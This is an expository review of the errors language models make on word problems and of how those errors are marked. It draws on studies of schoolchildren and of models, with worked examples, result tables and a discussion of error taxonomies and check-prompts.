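# How Language Models Go Wrong on Multi-Step Word Problems: Unwarranted Assumptions, Number Patterns, Spatial Reasoning and Calculation

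## What a word problem asks of a solver and what counts as an error

A word problem is a mathematical question about a situation described in ordinary language, such as how many buses a group needs for an outing. Verschaffel, Depaepe and Van Dooren (2020), in *Word Problems in Mathematics Education*, distinguish it from a bare sum like 4 + 5 = ? and from the quantitative questions people face in life, such as which loan to take. The text normally supplies the numbers, and most mistakes start when the solver has to work out what to do with them.

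Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve almost every ordinary school word problem. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, got 213 routine problems right on each of five attempts. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. We still need to explain which easy-looking problems models get wrong, and why.

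### From the text to a result

Mathematics educators have used this problem for decades. A party of 328 pensioners is going on a trip, and one bus seats 40. How many buses do they need?

A careful solver forms a situation model, a representation of what is happening in the story, before doing any mathematics. Here it includes 328 people who all have to travel and a whole number of 40-seat buses. The solver then builds a mathematical model, in which the task is to find the smallest whole number n for which 40n is at least 328. Division gives 328 ÷ 40 = 8.2, so n is 9. Finally, the solver checks the answer against the story. Nine buses have 360 seats, which is enough, while eight have 320 and leave eight people without a seat. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, describe the process as a cycle, because a solver whose result makes no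 sense in the story should go back to the beginning.

Many solvers skip the situation model. They pick out the numbers and the words that hint at an operation, and turn them straight into a calculation, which educators call direct translation. On the bus problem this gives 8.2, and it can fail on much simpler problems too. In *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems hard, Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) discuss one in which Joe has three marbles, Tom gives him some more, and Joe ends up with eight. The solver has to find how many Tom gave him. The word "more" suggests adding 3 and 8 to get 11, but a solver who pictures the marbles will subtract 3 from 8 and get the correct answer, 5.

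Hegarty et al. (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that weak solvers base their plan on numbers and keywords, while strong solvers base it on a model of the situation. Two experiments supported this, one tracking where solvers looked in the text and the other testing how well they remembered its meaning and exact wording. *Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (2026) examined how Chinese students handle sentences like "There are six students for every professor". Translating this sentence directly from left to right gives 6S = P, but the correct equation is S = 6P. Middle-school pupils relied mostly on direct translation. High-school and college students also translated directly when the word order matched the equation, but switched to analysis when it did not. Good solvers therefore still use direct translation, but they notice when it won't work.

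### Standard and problematic problems

Direct translation works on standard problems, which a solver can get right by applying arithmetic to the given numbers without thinking about the real situation. It fails on problematic problems, where that arithmetic gives a wrong answer because the real situation matters or the question makes no sense.

The usual illustration, retold by Strohmaier and colleagues, comes from a 1994 study of Flemish schoolchildren. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 m long, and the solver must work out how many 1 m planks he can get out of them. The answer is eight, because each long plank yields two short ones and a half-metre offcut, and two offcuts do not make a plank. Translating the text directly into arithmetic gives 4 × 2.5 = 10, which is wrong here but would be right if four 2.5-litre containers of water were poured into one-litre bottles. The numbers are the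 same in both problems, so the solver can only tell which answer is correct from everyday knowledge of wood and water.

Other problems have no single answer. If Bruce lives 17 km from school and Alice 8 km from it, the distance between their homes could be anything from 9 km (same direction) to 25 km (opposite directions). Some problems give numbers that are unrelated to the question. In a French experiment, researchers told first- and second-graders that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. According to Daroczy and colleagues, 76 of the 97 children calculated an age from those numbers.

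The evidence suggests that the children could think about the situation but rarely did so in ordinary mathematics lessons. De Corte and colleagues review a series of tests that mixed standard and problematic items in such lessons. Among 10- and 11-year-olds in Flanders, only 17% of reactions to the problematic items showed any sign of real-world knowledge. Warning pupils in advance that some problems might be unsolvable helped little, if at all, but changing the setting helped a great deal. In a study by DeFranco and Curcio, two of 20 children dealt sensibly with the bus problem on paper. When they had to telephone and order minivans to take classmates to a party, 16 of the 20 responded sensibly.

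So the children had the knowledge but had learned to keep it out of mathematics lessons. A 13-year-old in another of the studies admitted knowing all these things but said, "I would never think to include them in a math problem." De Corte and colleagues list the unwritten rules that pupils seem to follow: every problem is solvable, it has one exact numerical answer, and the solution uses the numbers in the text, almost certainly all of them. They concede that direct evidence for these beliefs is thin.

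Something similar may hold for language models. Strohmaier and colleagues surveyed 213 studies of models on word problems and found that 146 used GSM8K, a collection made up almost entirely of standard problems. They suspect that training has tuned models to standard problems, which would fit the lower scores they measured on problematic problems.

### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that ends the text. After "three plus two is", a trained model puts most of the probability on "five". If "plus" is changed to "minus", "one" becomes more likely. The model processes numbers the same way as words, so a story about planks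 and a line of algebra are the same sort of input.

Written-out working therefore helps the model as well as the reader. Each intermediate result a model writes down becomes part of the text that every later token depends on, and a long calculation is broken into short steps. Boye and Moëll (2025) recall in *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* that early models seemed capable of real reasoning especially when a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" called for it. But a wrong line also stays in the text, and later lines build on it. Boye and Moëll cite a 2024 study by Prabhakar and colleagues, who concluded that models combine noisy, probabilistic reasoning with memorised material, and that memorisation interferes more as the number of steps grows.

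A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models, from autumn 2024, were among the first. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o, an ordinary language model of the same year. Some systems can also pass the arithmetic to a calculator or a short program.

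Strohmaier and colleagues think that none of this amounts to a situation model. In their view, a language model translates directly, only far more effectively than pupils do, and gets into trouble in the same places. They infer this from how language models work and did not look inside one to test it. The mechanism alone does not settle the question, because a system that predicts the next word of a story about planks extremely well may need some representation of the planks. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue more modestly that training on next tokens favours text that is locally coherent, and that a derivation can look plausible line by line and still reach a wrong answer.

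### Marking the answer and the solution

The answer is the final result, and the solution is the reasoning offered for it. Either can be right while the other is wrong. Suppose someone solves the problem about Steve's planks by direct translation and miscalculates 4 × 2.5 as 8. The answer is correct, but both the method and the multiplication are wrong. Getting the right answer by luck is much more likely on questions of the form "Is it possible to …?", because "no" has a fair chance of being right whatever the reasoning.

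A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong final answer. Amjad and colleagues show a model's solution to a problem about two daughters who plant equal numbers of flowers. Twenty more flowers grow, ten die, and the harvest fills five baskets with four flowers each. The model correctly calculates that 5 × 4 = 20 flowers were harvested, sets up x + 20 − 10 = 20, finds x = 10 and divides by two to get five flowers per daughter. In the next line, which is its last, it gives the final answer as 6.

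Most benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI systems, score only the final answer, because a computer can easily check a number. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a weak proxy for sound reasoning, since a correct answer that was memorised or reached through errors that cancel out gets the same score as one reached by valid reasoning.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Boye and Moëll marked solutions as a teacher marks an exam, and among 400 responses to their fifty problems they found 21 right answers with wrong solutions and six wrong answers with right solutions. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad-level problems. Yet *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the answer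 and reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong. The paper's explanation is that so many answers are possible that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A lucky guess is less likely when a problem has many possible answers than when it asks a yes-or-no question. The marking also differed, since on MATH-500 another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each solution with a reference, while the human checkers of the olympiad problems also faulted reasoning that was merely incomplete. For word problems that ask for a strategy or whether something is possible, the answer alone is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

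Research on pupils has often erred in the other direction. Daroczy and colleagues note that many studies count a child as correct for choosing the right mathematical model, even if the child then miscalculates. Error rates for children and language models are therefore hard to compare unless the marking rules match. A language model's written working also may not faithfully record its internal computation, so a marker judges the argument as written.

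### Six kinds of error

Six kinds of error recur in the solutions that models give to word problems. The examples are invented.

- *Unwarranted assumption*: the solver uses a condition that is neither in the text nor follows from it. Ana and Ben share 12 sweets; how many does Ana get? "Six", though nobody mentioned equal shares.
- *Dropped condition*: the solver ignores a condition that is in the text. Lena buys three pens at £2 each with a voucher for £1 off; what does she pay? "£6."
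- *Unstated requirement missed*: the solver overlooks a fact that any adult would supply. Three people want to cross a river in a rowing boat for two; how many crossings does it take? "Two", as if the boat came back by itself.
- *Pattern followed without proof*: the solver extends a regularity from a few cases. One straight cut divides a pizza into at most 2 pieces and two cuts into at most 4; what is the most that three can make? "Eight", when a drawing shows seven.
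- *Spatial error*: the solver misjudges a physical layout. Five posts stand in a row with 2 m between neighbours; how far is the first from the last? "10 m", when five posts have only four gaps.
- *Calculation slip*: the method is sound and one step of arithmetic or algebra is wrong. Seven boxes hold 16 eggs each; how many eggs are there? "7 × 16 = 102."

These kinds of error overlap. Someone who gets ten planks out of Steve's four has either assumed that offcuts can be joined or missed that a plank must be a single piece of wood, and it is seldom clear from the written solution which. A marker can apply these labels without knowing what caused the mistake. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define failure more broadly, as any response that departs significantly from expected logic, relevance or fact, and they sort failures partly by origin and reach.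 They trace some failures to the way language models are built, limit others to particular domains, and call those that come and go with small changes in the question robustness issues. If a model applied Lena's voucher in one wording of the problem and forgot it in another, they would class that as a robustness issue, whichever label a marker gave the error.

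## Fifty new problems marked by hand

Boye and Moëll tested eight language models in February 2025. They wanted problems that no model had seen in training, so they invented 46 of the fifty and took the other four from a Swedish puzzle book. All fifty need only school mathematics, without trigonometry or calculus, but many are harder than a textbook exercise.

One problem asks for the sides of a rectangle. The sides are whole numbers, and the area and perimeter add up to 9793. If the sides are a and b, then ab + 2a + 2b = 9793. Adding 4 to both sides gives (a + 2)(b + 2) = 9797, which is 97 × 101. Both factors are prime, so the sides must be 95 and 99. Six of the models solved it, but GPT-4o and Mixtral did not.

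Some of the problems come in pairs that look alike. In one pair, ten digits are picked at random, and the solver has to find the probability that their product is odd in one problem and that their sum is odd in the other. The product is odd only if every digit is odd, so its probability is 1 in 1024. The probability for the sum is one half, because whatever the first nine digits are, the tenth is as likely to make the total odd as even.

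In many of the others, the solver must either construct something or explain why it is impossible. Each model got one attempt at each problem. One experienced teacher read all 400 responses and marked the answer and the solution separately.

| Model | Maker | Problems solved, out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 40 | 67–89% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 37 | 60–84% |
| deepseek-r1 | DeepSeek | 36 | 58–83% |
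| o1-preview | OpenAI | 30 | 46–72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | 23 | 33–60% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 14 | 17–42% |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | 10 | 11–33% |
| Mixtral | Mistral AI | 0 | 0–7% |

A right answer was not enough to score. Mixtral answered at least one problem correctly and still ended on zero.

The four reasoning models (o3-mini, o1, deepseek-r1 and o1-preview) solved 143 problems between them out of a possible 200, and the other four models solved 47. That gap is far too large to be chance, but the order among the top three could be. The intervals in the last column show roughly which success rates on many similar problems would fit each score, and those for o3-mini and deepseek-r1 overlap for most of their length.

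The intervals use Wilson's formula, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) both recommend for small sets of right-or-wrong questions. The usual textbook formula works poorly for such small sets. For Mixtral's score of zero out of fifty, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model could never solve such a problem.

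Since every model faced the same fifty problems, one can also compare two models problem by problem. o3-mini solved four more than deepseek-r1. Even if o3-mini solved every problem that deepseek-r1 did, the two would differ on only four problems, and if they were equally good, the same model would solve all four by chance one time in eight.

### Right answers with wrong solutions

The two marks agreed on 373 of the 400 responses. The 21 right answers with wrong solutions were about one in ten of all right answers.

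Luck probably explains many of the 21 cases, because several of the problems are easy to guess. One problem asks whether the page numbers on 15 sheets, removed at random from a book, can add up to 2000. They can't, because the two page numbers on a sheet are consecutive, so their sum is odd, and fifteen odd numbers have an odd total. Mixtral and deepseek-r1 both gave the right answer with wrong reasoning. Another eight cases came from two problems, one about an extended tic-tac-toe board and one about columns of powers of two.

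A solver can also get the right answer while proving only half of what is required. In the cube problem, for example, the solver must determine whether the numbers 1 to 12 can go on the twelve edges of a cube, one on each, so that the four edges of every face have the same sum, and if so, find that sum.

If they can, the six equal face sums add up to 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 2 × 78 = 156, because every edge belongs to two faces and its number is counted twice. Each face sum must therefore be 156/6 = 26.

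The answer "yes, 26" is correct, but the argument so far shows only that the face sums must be 26 if a labelling exists. The solver still has to produce one. In one that works, the four upright edges carry 1, 12, 2 and 11, going round the cube.

| Side face | Its two uprights | Top edge | Bottom edge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1 and 12 | 10 | 3 | 26 |
| Right | 12 and 2 | 4 | 8 | 26 |
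| Back | 2 and 11 | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| Left | 11 and 1 | 5 | 9 | 26 |

The top face sums to 10 + 4 + 7 + 5 = 26 and the bottom face to 3 + 8 + 6 + 9 = 26, so the correct answer is yes.

A computer search posted in *numbering edges of a cube from 1 to 12* (2014), a thread on a question-and-answer site, found only 960 such labellings among the 479,001,600 ways of placing the numbers. There are 20 if rotations and mirror images count as the same labelling. Yet one contributor found a labelling with pen and paper by pairing numbers that add up to 13 and backtracking once from a dead end.

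Replacing the 12 with 99 shows why the missing half matters. The numbers on the edges now add up to 165, twice that is 330, and 330/6 = 55. This is a whole number, so the new numbers also pass the divisibility test. But the edge with 99 on it belongs to two faces, and neither can have a sum of 55.

Boye and Moëll's set contains a more natural example of the same trap. The task is to decide whether ten line segments, with lengths 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, can form a square if each is used exactly once. The lengths add up to 100, which divides evenly into four sides of 25. But 25 is odd, and only an odd number of odd lengths can add up to it. The longest segment is 19, so each side needs at least three segments. Four sides need at least twelve, and there are only ten, so the square is impossible. The first eight odd numbers do form a square, with sides 1 + 15, 3 + 13, 5 + 11 and 7 + 9.

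A failed divisibility check is enough to prove that an arrangement is impossible. *Kvant Math Problem 142* asks for a proof that the numbers 1 to 12 cannot be placed on a cube's edges so that the three edges at every corner have the same sum. Every edge has two ends, so the eight corner sums again total 156. Each would have to be 19.5, which is impossible with whole numbers. R-bloggers' *le monde puzzle 13* (2011) rules out a similar arrangement in the same way, since its total of 132 is not divisible by 8. A solver who has seen such arguments may well use the same calculation for the faces, where it proves much less.

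The six sound solutions with wrong answers are easier to understand. One problem asks how many of the first ten million positive integers contain a 7. The quickest method is to count those that don't. If we write the numbers from 0 to 9,999,999 with seven digits each, avoiding 7 leaves nine choices for every digit, so 9⁷ = 4,782,969 of them have no 7. Swapping 0 for 10,000,000 doesn't change this count, since neither contains a 7. The other 5,217,031 integers contain a 7. The marker accepted GPT-4o's solution to this problem but rejected its answer.

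### The errors that students also make

Boye and Moëll recognised most of the models' mistakes from their students. They list six errors that both make: getting arithmetic wrong, disregarding constraints, making unwarranted assumptions, trusting early numerical evidence too much, forcing a problem into a known solution method, and failing to find the key idea. Their example of an unwarranted assumption came from a problem about a sequence drawn from two sets, and their example of trusting early evidence too much came from one about columns of prime numbers.

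The paper's example of a disregarded constraint is a problem with an invented definition. A set of positive integers is "progressive" if at least three of its members belong to an arithmetic progression whose common difference is greater than 1. The members need not be consecutive terms of the progression. The problem statement includes the example of 2, 6 and 42, which qualify because all three occur in 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The task is to determine whether there is a set of five or more numbers that is not progressive.

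No such set exists, because any five whole numbers include at least three odd numbers or at least three even ones, and those three all lie in a progression that goes up in twos. Only o1 and o3-mini got this right. The other models offered sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, arguing that the gaps between neighbouring members are unequal. But 2, 4 and 8 are all even, like the numbers in the example the models had been given. Boye and Moëll suspect that the models followed the usual meaning of an arithmetic progression, learned in training, instead of the text of the problem. This explanation is plausible, though Boye and Moëll had no way to test it.

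They single out the failure to make unstated common-sense assumptions as an error "rather unique to models". In a problem about a bet between a swimmer and a runner, o1-preview had the runner cross the pool on foot.

This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because research on schoolchildren found the same kind of error in children who answered that 8.2 buses were needed. The causes may still differ. The children seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not used it in class, and the single example of the wet runner is not enough to show whether something similar is true of o1-preview.

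Two other groups checked model solutions by hand that spring, using much harder olympiad problems, and found some of the same faults. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) describes "proof by example", in which a model draws a general conclusion from a few cases, and cases where a model proposes strategies without showing that they work. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that flawed logic was the most common fault. o3-mini, the top scorer on Boye and Moëll's problems, often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial".

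The lists differ on arithmetic. The models in *Proof or Bluff?* were generally strong at calculation, while Boye and Moëll list arithmetic errors first, though they do not rank the list by frequency. They also tested older and weaker models such as Mixtral and Llama 3.3.

### How reliable the marks are

All the results so far depend on one person's judgement, and even experts make mistakes when they mark proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and had two judges mark about a tenth of them. The judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both marked. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so p is about 5%.

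At that rate, one marker would misjudge about 20 solutions out of 400. That would hardly affect the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o, but it could considerably change the count of 21 right answers with wrong solutions. The proofs in the corpus were mostly for olympiad-style problems, though, and school-level work may be easier to mark. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second marker gave the same score as the first to 41 of 50 answers from high-school exams, and never differed by two points or more.

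Using a language model as the marker would probably have made things worse. Mao and colleagues tried four models, and none matched the experts' score exactly on more than 38% of the students' answers. The models did better on solutions written by other models, where the best reached 67.6%. Of the 64 serious disagreements the researchers examined between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts on students' work, they attributed 20 to leniency about gaps in the logic, such as a missing sufficient condition. A cube solution without a labelling has this kind of gap.

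The answer key also has at least one error. One problem involves five triangles whose fifteen angles are the whole numbers of degrees from 1 to 10 and from 167 to 171. The solver may name an angle and ask an oracle which triangle it belongs to. The task is to find the smallest number of questions that guarantees the solver can match every angle to its triangle. Boye and Moëll give the answer as six, but five always suffice.

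Each triangle has exactly one large angle, since two would already exceed 180 degrees. The two small angles beside 169 must then add up to 11, those beside 168 to 12, and so on. Boye and Moëll correctly found that this leaves eight ways to pair the small angles:

| Beside 171 | Beside 170 | Beside 169 | Beside 168 | Beside 167 | First match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 1, 9 | 3, 8 | 2, 10 | 6, 7 | 8 with 169 |
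| 3, 6 | 1, 9 | 4, 7 | 2, 10 | 5, 8 | 4 with 169 |
| 2, 7 | 1, 9 | 5, 6 | 4, 8 | 3, 10 | 4 with 8 |
| 1, 8 | 3, 7 | 5, 6 | 2, 10 | 4, 9 | 5 with 169 |
| 2, 7 | 4, 6 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 5, 8 | 5 with 8 |
| 4, 5 | 2, 8 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 6, 7 | 5 with 4 |
| 3, 6 | 2, 8 | 1, 10 | 5, 7 | 4, 9 | 9 with 4 |
| 1, 8 | 4, 6 | 2, 9 | 5, 7 | 3, 10 | 9 with 169 |

The solver asks about 169, 8, 4, 5 and 9 in that order, stopping as soon as an angle shares a triangle with an earlier one. The last column gives this first match for each pairing. All eight matches are different, so the solver can tell from the match which pairing is true. The solver then uses any remaining questions on triangles that the oracle has not yet named. If the match comes at the second question, the solver has identified one triangle and has three questions left for three more, and the last triangle follows by elimination. A later match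 leaves fewer questions, but correspondingly fewer triangles to identify.

Four questions are too few, because with five possible replies to each they can separate at most 5⁴ = 625 cases, and the eight pairings and 120 ways of naming the triangles make 8 × 120 = 960. The right answer is therefore five, which Gemini gave without a working strategy. Its response should have been counted as a 22nd case of a right answer with a wrong solution. The answer key is also wrong on a problem about dice. Neither mistake changes the overall pattern, but with fifty problems each one is worth two percentage points.

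Boye and Moëll also acknowledge that a second or third attempt at a problem might have gone better. *ProofJudge* (2026), a test of language models as judges of proofs, ran each judge three times and warns that a single run will show differences that further runs do not confirm. Boye and Moëll also could not see the working that o1, o1-preview, o3-mini and Gemini produced before their final text. A model may have found a labelling of the cube there and not reported it. The teacher's mark would then be correct for the write-up but understate what the model did.

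They also could not be sure that the problems were new to the models. The cube problem, at least, was already on the web, both in the thread from 2014 and on the puzzle site Braingle, which has it as *Cube Edges*, with the argument for 26 and a finished labelling. The study is also inconsistent in one place, where o1's solution to the two-set sequence is correct according to the text but wrong according to the table of results.

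### Newer models

All eight models are now outdated. Song and colleagues cite the study in their survey, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the fifty problems on models from 2026. A rerun would be harder to interpret than the original, because Boye and Moëll printed all fifty problems in their paper and newer models may have been trained on them.

Later models still sometimes reached right answers by wrong solutions. In mid-2025, Dekoninck and colleagues tested two of them on competition problems with a definite final answer. When they also required a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

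Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a related fault in models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted correct answers reached by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula, extending a pattern from a few cases, or checking a guess against conditions that other answers might also meet. Three language models, calibrated against experts' marks, judged the solutions. On 200 easy mathematics problems, 99.5% of the answers were correct, and the judges flagged only 0.5% of the solutions.

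On competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the judges flagged shortcuts in 8.2% of the correct answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% of those from GPT-5.5 and 44.1% of those from GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison. The real shares are probably higher, since the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. Boye and Moëll's fifty problems fall between these two levels of difficulty. A current model would probably solve most of them soundly, and if it reached any right answers through wrong solutions, it would most likely do so on the hardest problems.

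## 583 wrong solutions sorted into 21 kinds of error

Boye and Moëll's fifty problems are too few to show which mistakes are common. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) gave the 5,000 test problems of MATH to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, then classified by hand the errors in 583 solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B is far from a frontier model and had solved ten of Boye and Moëll's fifty problems.

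MATH contains problems from secondary school to the first years of university, only some of which are word problems. In one word problem from the hardest of its five levels, a car drives 120 miles from A to B at 60 miles per hour and returns by the same road, averaging 45 miles per hour for the round trip. The solver must find the return speed. At 45 miles per hour, the 240-mile round trip takes 5 hours 20 minutes, and the outward half takes 2 hours. That leaves 3 hours 20 minutes for the 120 miles back, which is 36 miles per hour. A solver who assumes that 45 is halfway between the two speeds will answer 30.

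Llama had one attempt at each problem. Yoshida and colleagues left out responses that hit a length limit before reaching an answer, and answers that were right but written differently from the key, such as 1 − √2 for −√2 + 1. Nearly half of the remaining 583 problems came from the hardest level. The 583 included 26% of the geometry problems in the test set but only 3.5% of the algebra problems.

The broad categories came from earlier studies, including Boye and Moëll's. Yoshida and colleagues then grouped similar errors within each category until they had 21 classes.

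| Category | Labels | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 230 | Theorem applied without its prerequisites, or its conclusion mishandled (77); conclusion does not follow (57); wrong choice among candidate answers (38); unsuitable strategy (18); wrong values put into a formula (14); conditions mishandled in the reasoning (12); regularity wrongly formulated (9); inappropriate operation, such as rounding (5) |
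| Understanding the problem | 185 | Figure, table or graph misread (69); condition ignored (53); condition invented (31); condition misinterpreted (27); range or comparison misinterpreted (5) |
| Calculation and algebra | 135 | Arithmetic (61); algebra (39); miscounting (31); size or order of numbers (4) |
| Concept knowledge | 32 | Theorem or formula misremembered (19); concepts confused (13) |
| Others | 52 | Correct result miscopied into the final answer (37); no error (15) |

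The labels add up to 634 because some solutions have more than one. In the 15 cases without an error, either the answer key was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable. In the 37 miscopied results, the solution is sound but the answer is wrong, as in the one about the two daughters' flowers.

The 69 errors from misread diagrams are weak evidence about reasoning. MATH stores its diagrams as drawing code and Llama-3.3-70B accepts only text, so the model had to work out each picture from coordinates. A model that accepts images might avoid many of these errors.

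The largest class, applying a theorem without its prerequisites, has 77 labels and overlaps with the class for invented conditions. For example, a solver who uses Pythagoras' theorem in a triangle that was not stated to be right-angled makes both errors. The 31 invented conditions therefore probably undercount the unwarranted assumptions. Spatial errors have no class of their own because Yoshida and colleagues dropped categories tied to one branch of mathematics, such as geometric errors.

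### The egg problem

One of the 53 ignored conditions comes from a problem about a friend who has at least 200 eggs. One egg is left over whether the eggs are stored in boxes of 12 or boxes of 13. The task is to find the smallest number of eggs the friend could have.

If the number is N, then N − 1 is divisible by both 12 and 13. These have no common factor, so N − 1 is a multiple of 12 × 13 = 156, and N is 1, 157, 313, 469 and so on. The first of these that is at least 200 is 313.

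Llama answered 157. Its method was sound, but when it restated the problem at the start, it mentioned both kinds of box and left out the 200. The error is purely a dropped condition, since every later step would still have been useful with the 200 included.

The solution has a second, smaller flaw. Llama wrote that the smallest possible value of N − 1 is 156, but 0 is also possible, because a single egg fills no box and is left over both times. So 157 would be wrong even without the 200 in the problem. A marker could easily overlook this, since a collection normally means more than one egg.

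### A prompt that asks the model to check

Yoshida and colleagues turned eight of the classes, which account for 309 of the 634 labels, into five questions for the model to consider at each step:

- Have you extracted all the conditions in the text?
- Have you introduced assumptions that the problem does not state?
- Have you verified the prerequisites of the theorems and formulas you use?
- Does the result satisfy all the conditions of the problem?
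- Is it clear what each step does and why it is valid?

None of these questions is about calculation or figures. With them in its prompt, Llama found that 157 was less than 200, added another 156 and got 313.

The researchers used 700 of the test problems to settle the wording of the prompts and the other 4,300 to compare four prompts. The first was a standard request to reason step by step. The second added a general instruction to pay attention. The third added two broad questions about whether each step was logically valid and whether the model had understood the problem. The fourth added the five specific questions. The table gives the average number of wrong answers over ten runs.

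| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | gemma-2-27b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,110.9 | 691.7 | 2,058.1 |
| Pay attention | 1,104.8 | 596.2 | 2,067.7 |
| Two coarse questions | 1,102.0 | 473.8 | 2,067.0 |
| Five specific questions | 1,078.5 | 442.5 | 2,021.6 |

The five questions worked best for every model, but only Qwen improved much. Its wrong answers fell by 36%, compared with 3% for Llama and 2% for gemma. The two coarse questions alone cut Qwen's wrong answers to 473.8, which is 87% of the full reduction, so the fine classes explain little of it. For Llama and gemma, the specific questions mattered more than the coarse ones, but they removed fewer than 40 wrong answers out of 4,300.

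Some of the answers counted as wrong in this experiment may have been correct, because Yoshida and colleagues accepted only exact matches to the key, without the extra check for equivalent forms. Llama's error rate with the standard prompt was 26%, whereas the 583 failures they had classified were only 12% of the test set. The samples and settings differ a little, and the 583 exclude responses that ran out of room, but a gap this wide suggests that many correct answers were marked wrong because of their form. If so, a prompt could lower the error count by changing how a model writes its answers. Yoshida and colleagues did not classify the remaining errors, so it is unknown whether the questions reduced the kinds of error they targeted.

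In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models and had GPT-4o describe what was wrong with each. They then tailored a warning to each new problem by adding descriptions of errors on related topics to the prompt. On MATH, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 51.9% to 78.2% and GPT-4o's from 76.6% to 79.2%.

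The first of these gains looks suspiciously large. All four models in the main test on MATH ended at about 78% to 80%, although they had started between 52% and 77%. The collection included wrong solutions to MATH problems, and GPT-4o had seen the correct answers when it described those solutions, so the warnings may have contained hints. But GPT-4o also improved by more than seven points on a separate set of problems that the collection didn't draw on.

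The case for prompting models to check their work assumes that they can repair a mistake once they suspect it, but seldom suspect it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on four small open models, which had to state their confidence after every step. At the step with their first error, they stated 95% to 99.9% confidence on average. When Theron changed the stated confidence at that step to 10%, the models recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when it read 95%. But inserting low confidence at a correct step lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points. A general instruction to check carries the same risk, because it can also raise doubts about correct steps.

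### Which label, and at which step

Yoshida and colleagues classified the errors by hand because earlier studies had found language models unreliable at this. But people also disagree about which class an error belongs in, and they do not report how often two people would have put the same error in the same class.

Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, used eight types of error to compare two ways of training a model. They count the use of an unsuitable theorem or strategy as a conceptual error, where Yoshida and colleagues count it as a failure of logic. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, label each step as correct, a procedural error, a conceptual error or an impasse. Their conceptual errors include misunderstanding the problem and faulty reasoning between steps. A rough re-sorting of the 634 labels shows how much depends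 on the definition:

| Definition of a conceptual error | Labels |
|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | 32 |
| Yari and Koto | about 127 |
| Zhang and Graf | up to 447 |

Yoshida and colleagues infer from the low count of 32 that models have the mathematical knowledge they need but fail at reasoning. They may be right, but the count is weak evidence, because a solver who applies a theorem where it doesn't hold may have reasoned carelessly or may never have properly learned the theorem's conditions.

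Broad categories fixed in advance are also hard to apply consistently. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine of them, it labelled errors correctly 36% of the time and often gave a different label when asked again. They then automatically grouped GPT-4o's free-text descriptions of errors into 39 clusters. With categories derived this way, its accuracy rose to 83%. These categories may have been easier for GPT-4o to use because they came from its own descriptions, but Claude 3.5 improved about as much.

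In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and a language model each used 17 error codes to label the same records of AI systems working on reasoning tasks. The model agreed with the people on 88% of the decisions about whether a code applied, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. Chance inflates this figure, because most codes do not apply to most records and two markers who nearly always say "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74% of the decisions.

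Zhang and Graf report a kappa of 0.74 between o1 and an expert on 70 steps of long multiplication, and 0.37 for GPT-4o. But the expert checked labels that the models had already assigned, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently.

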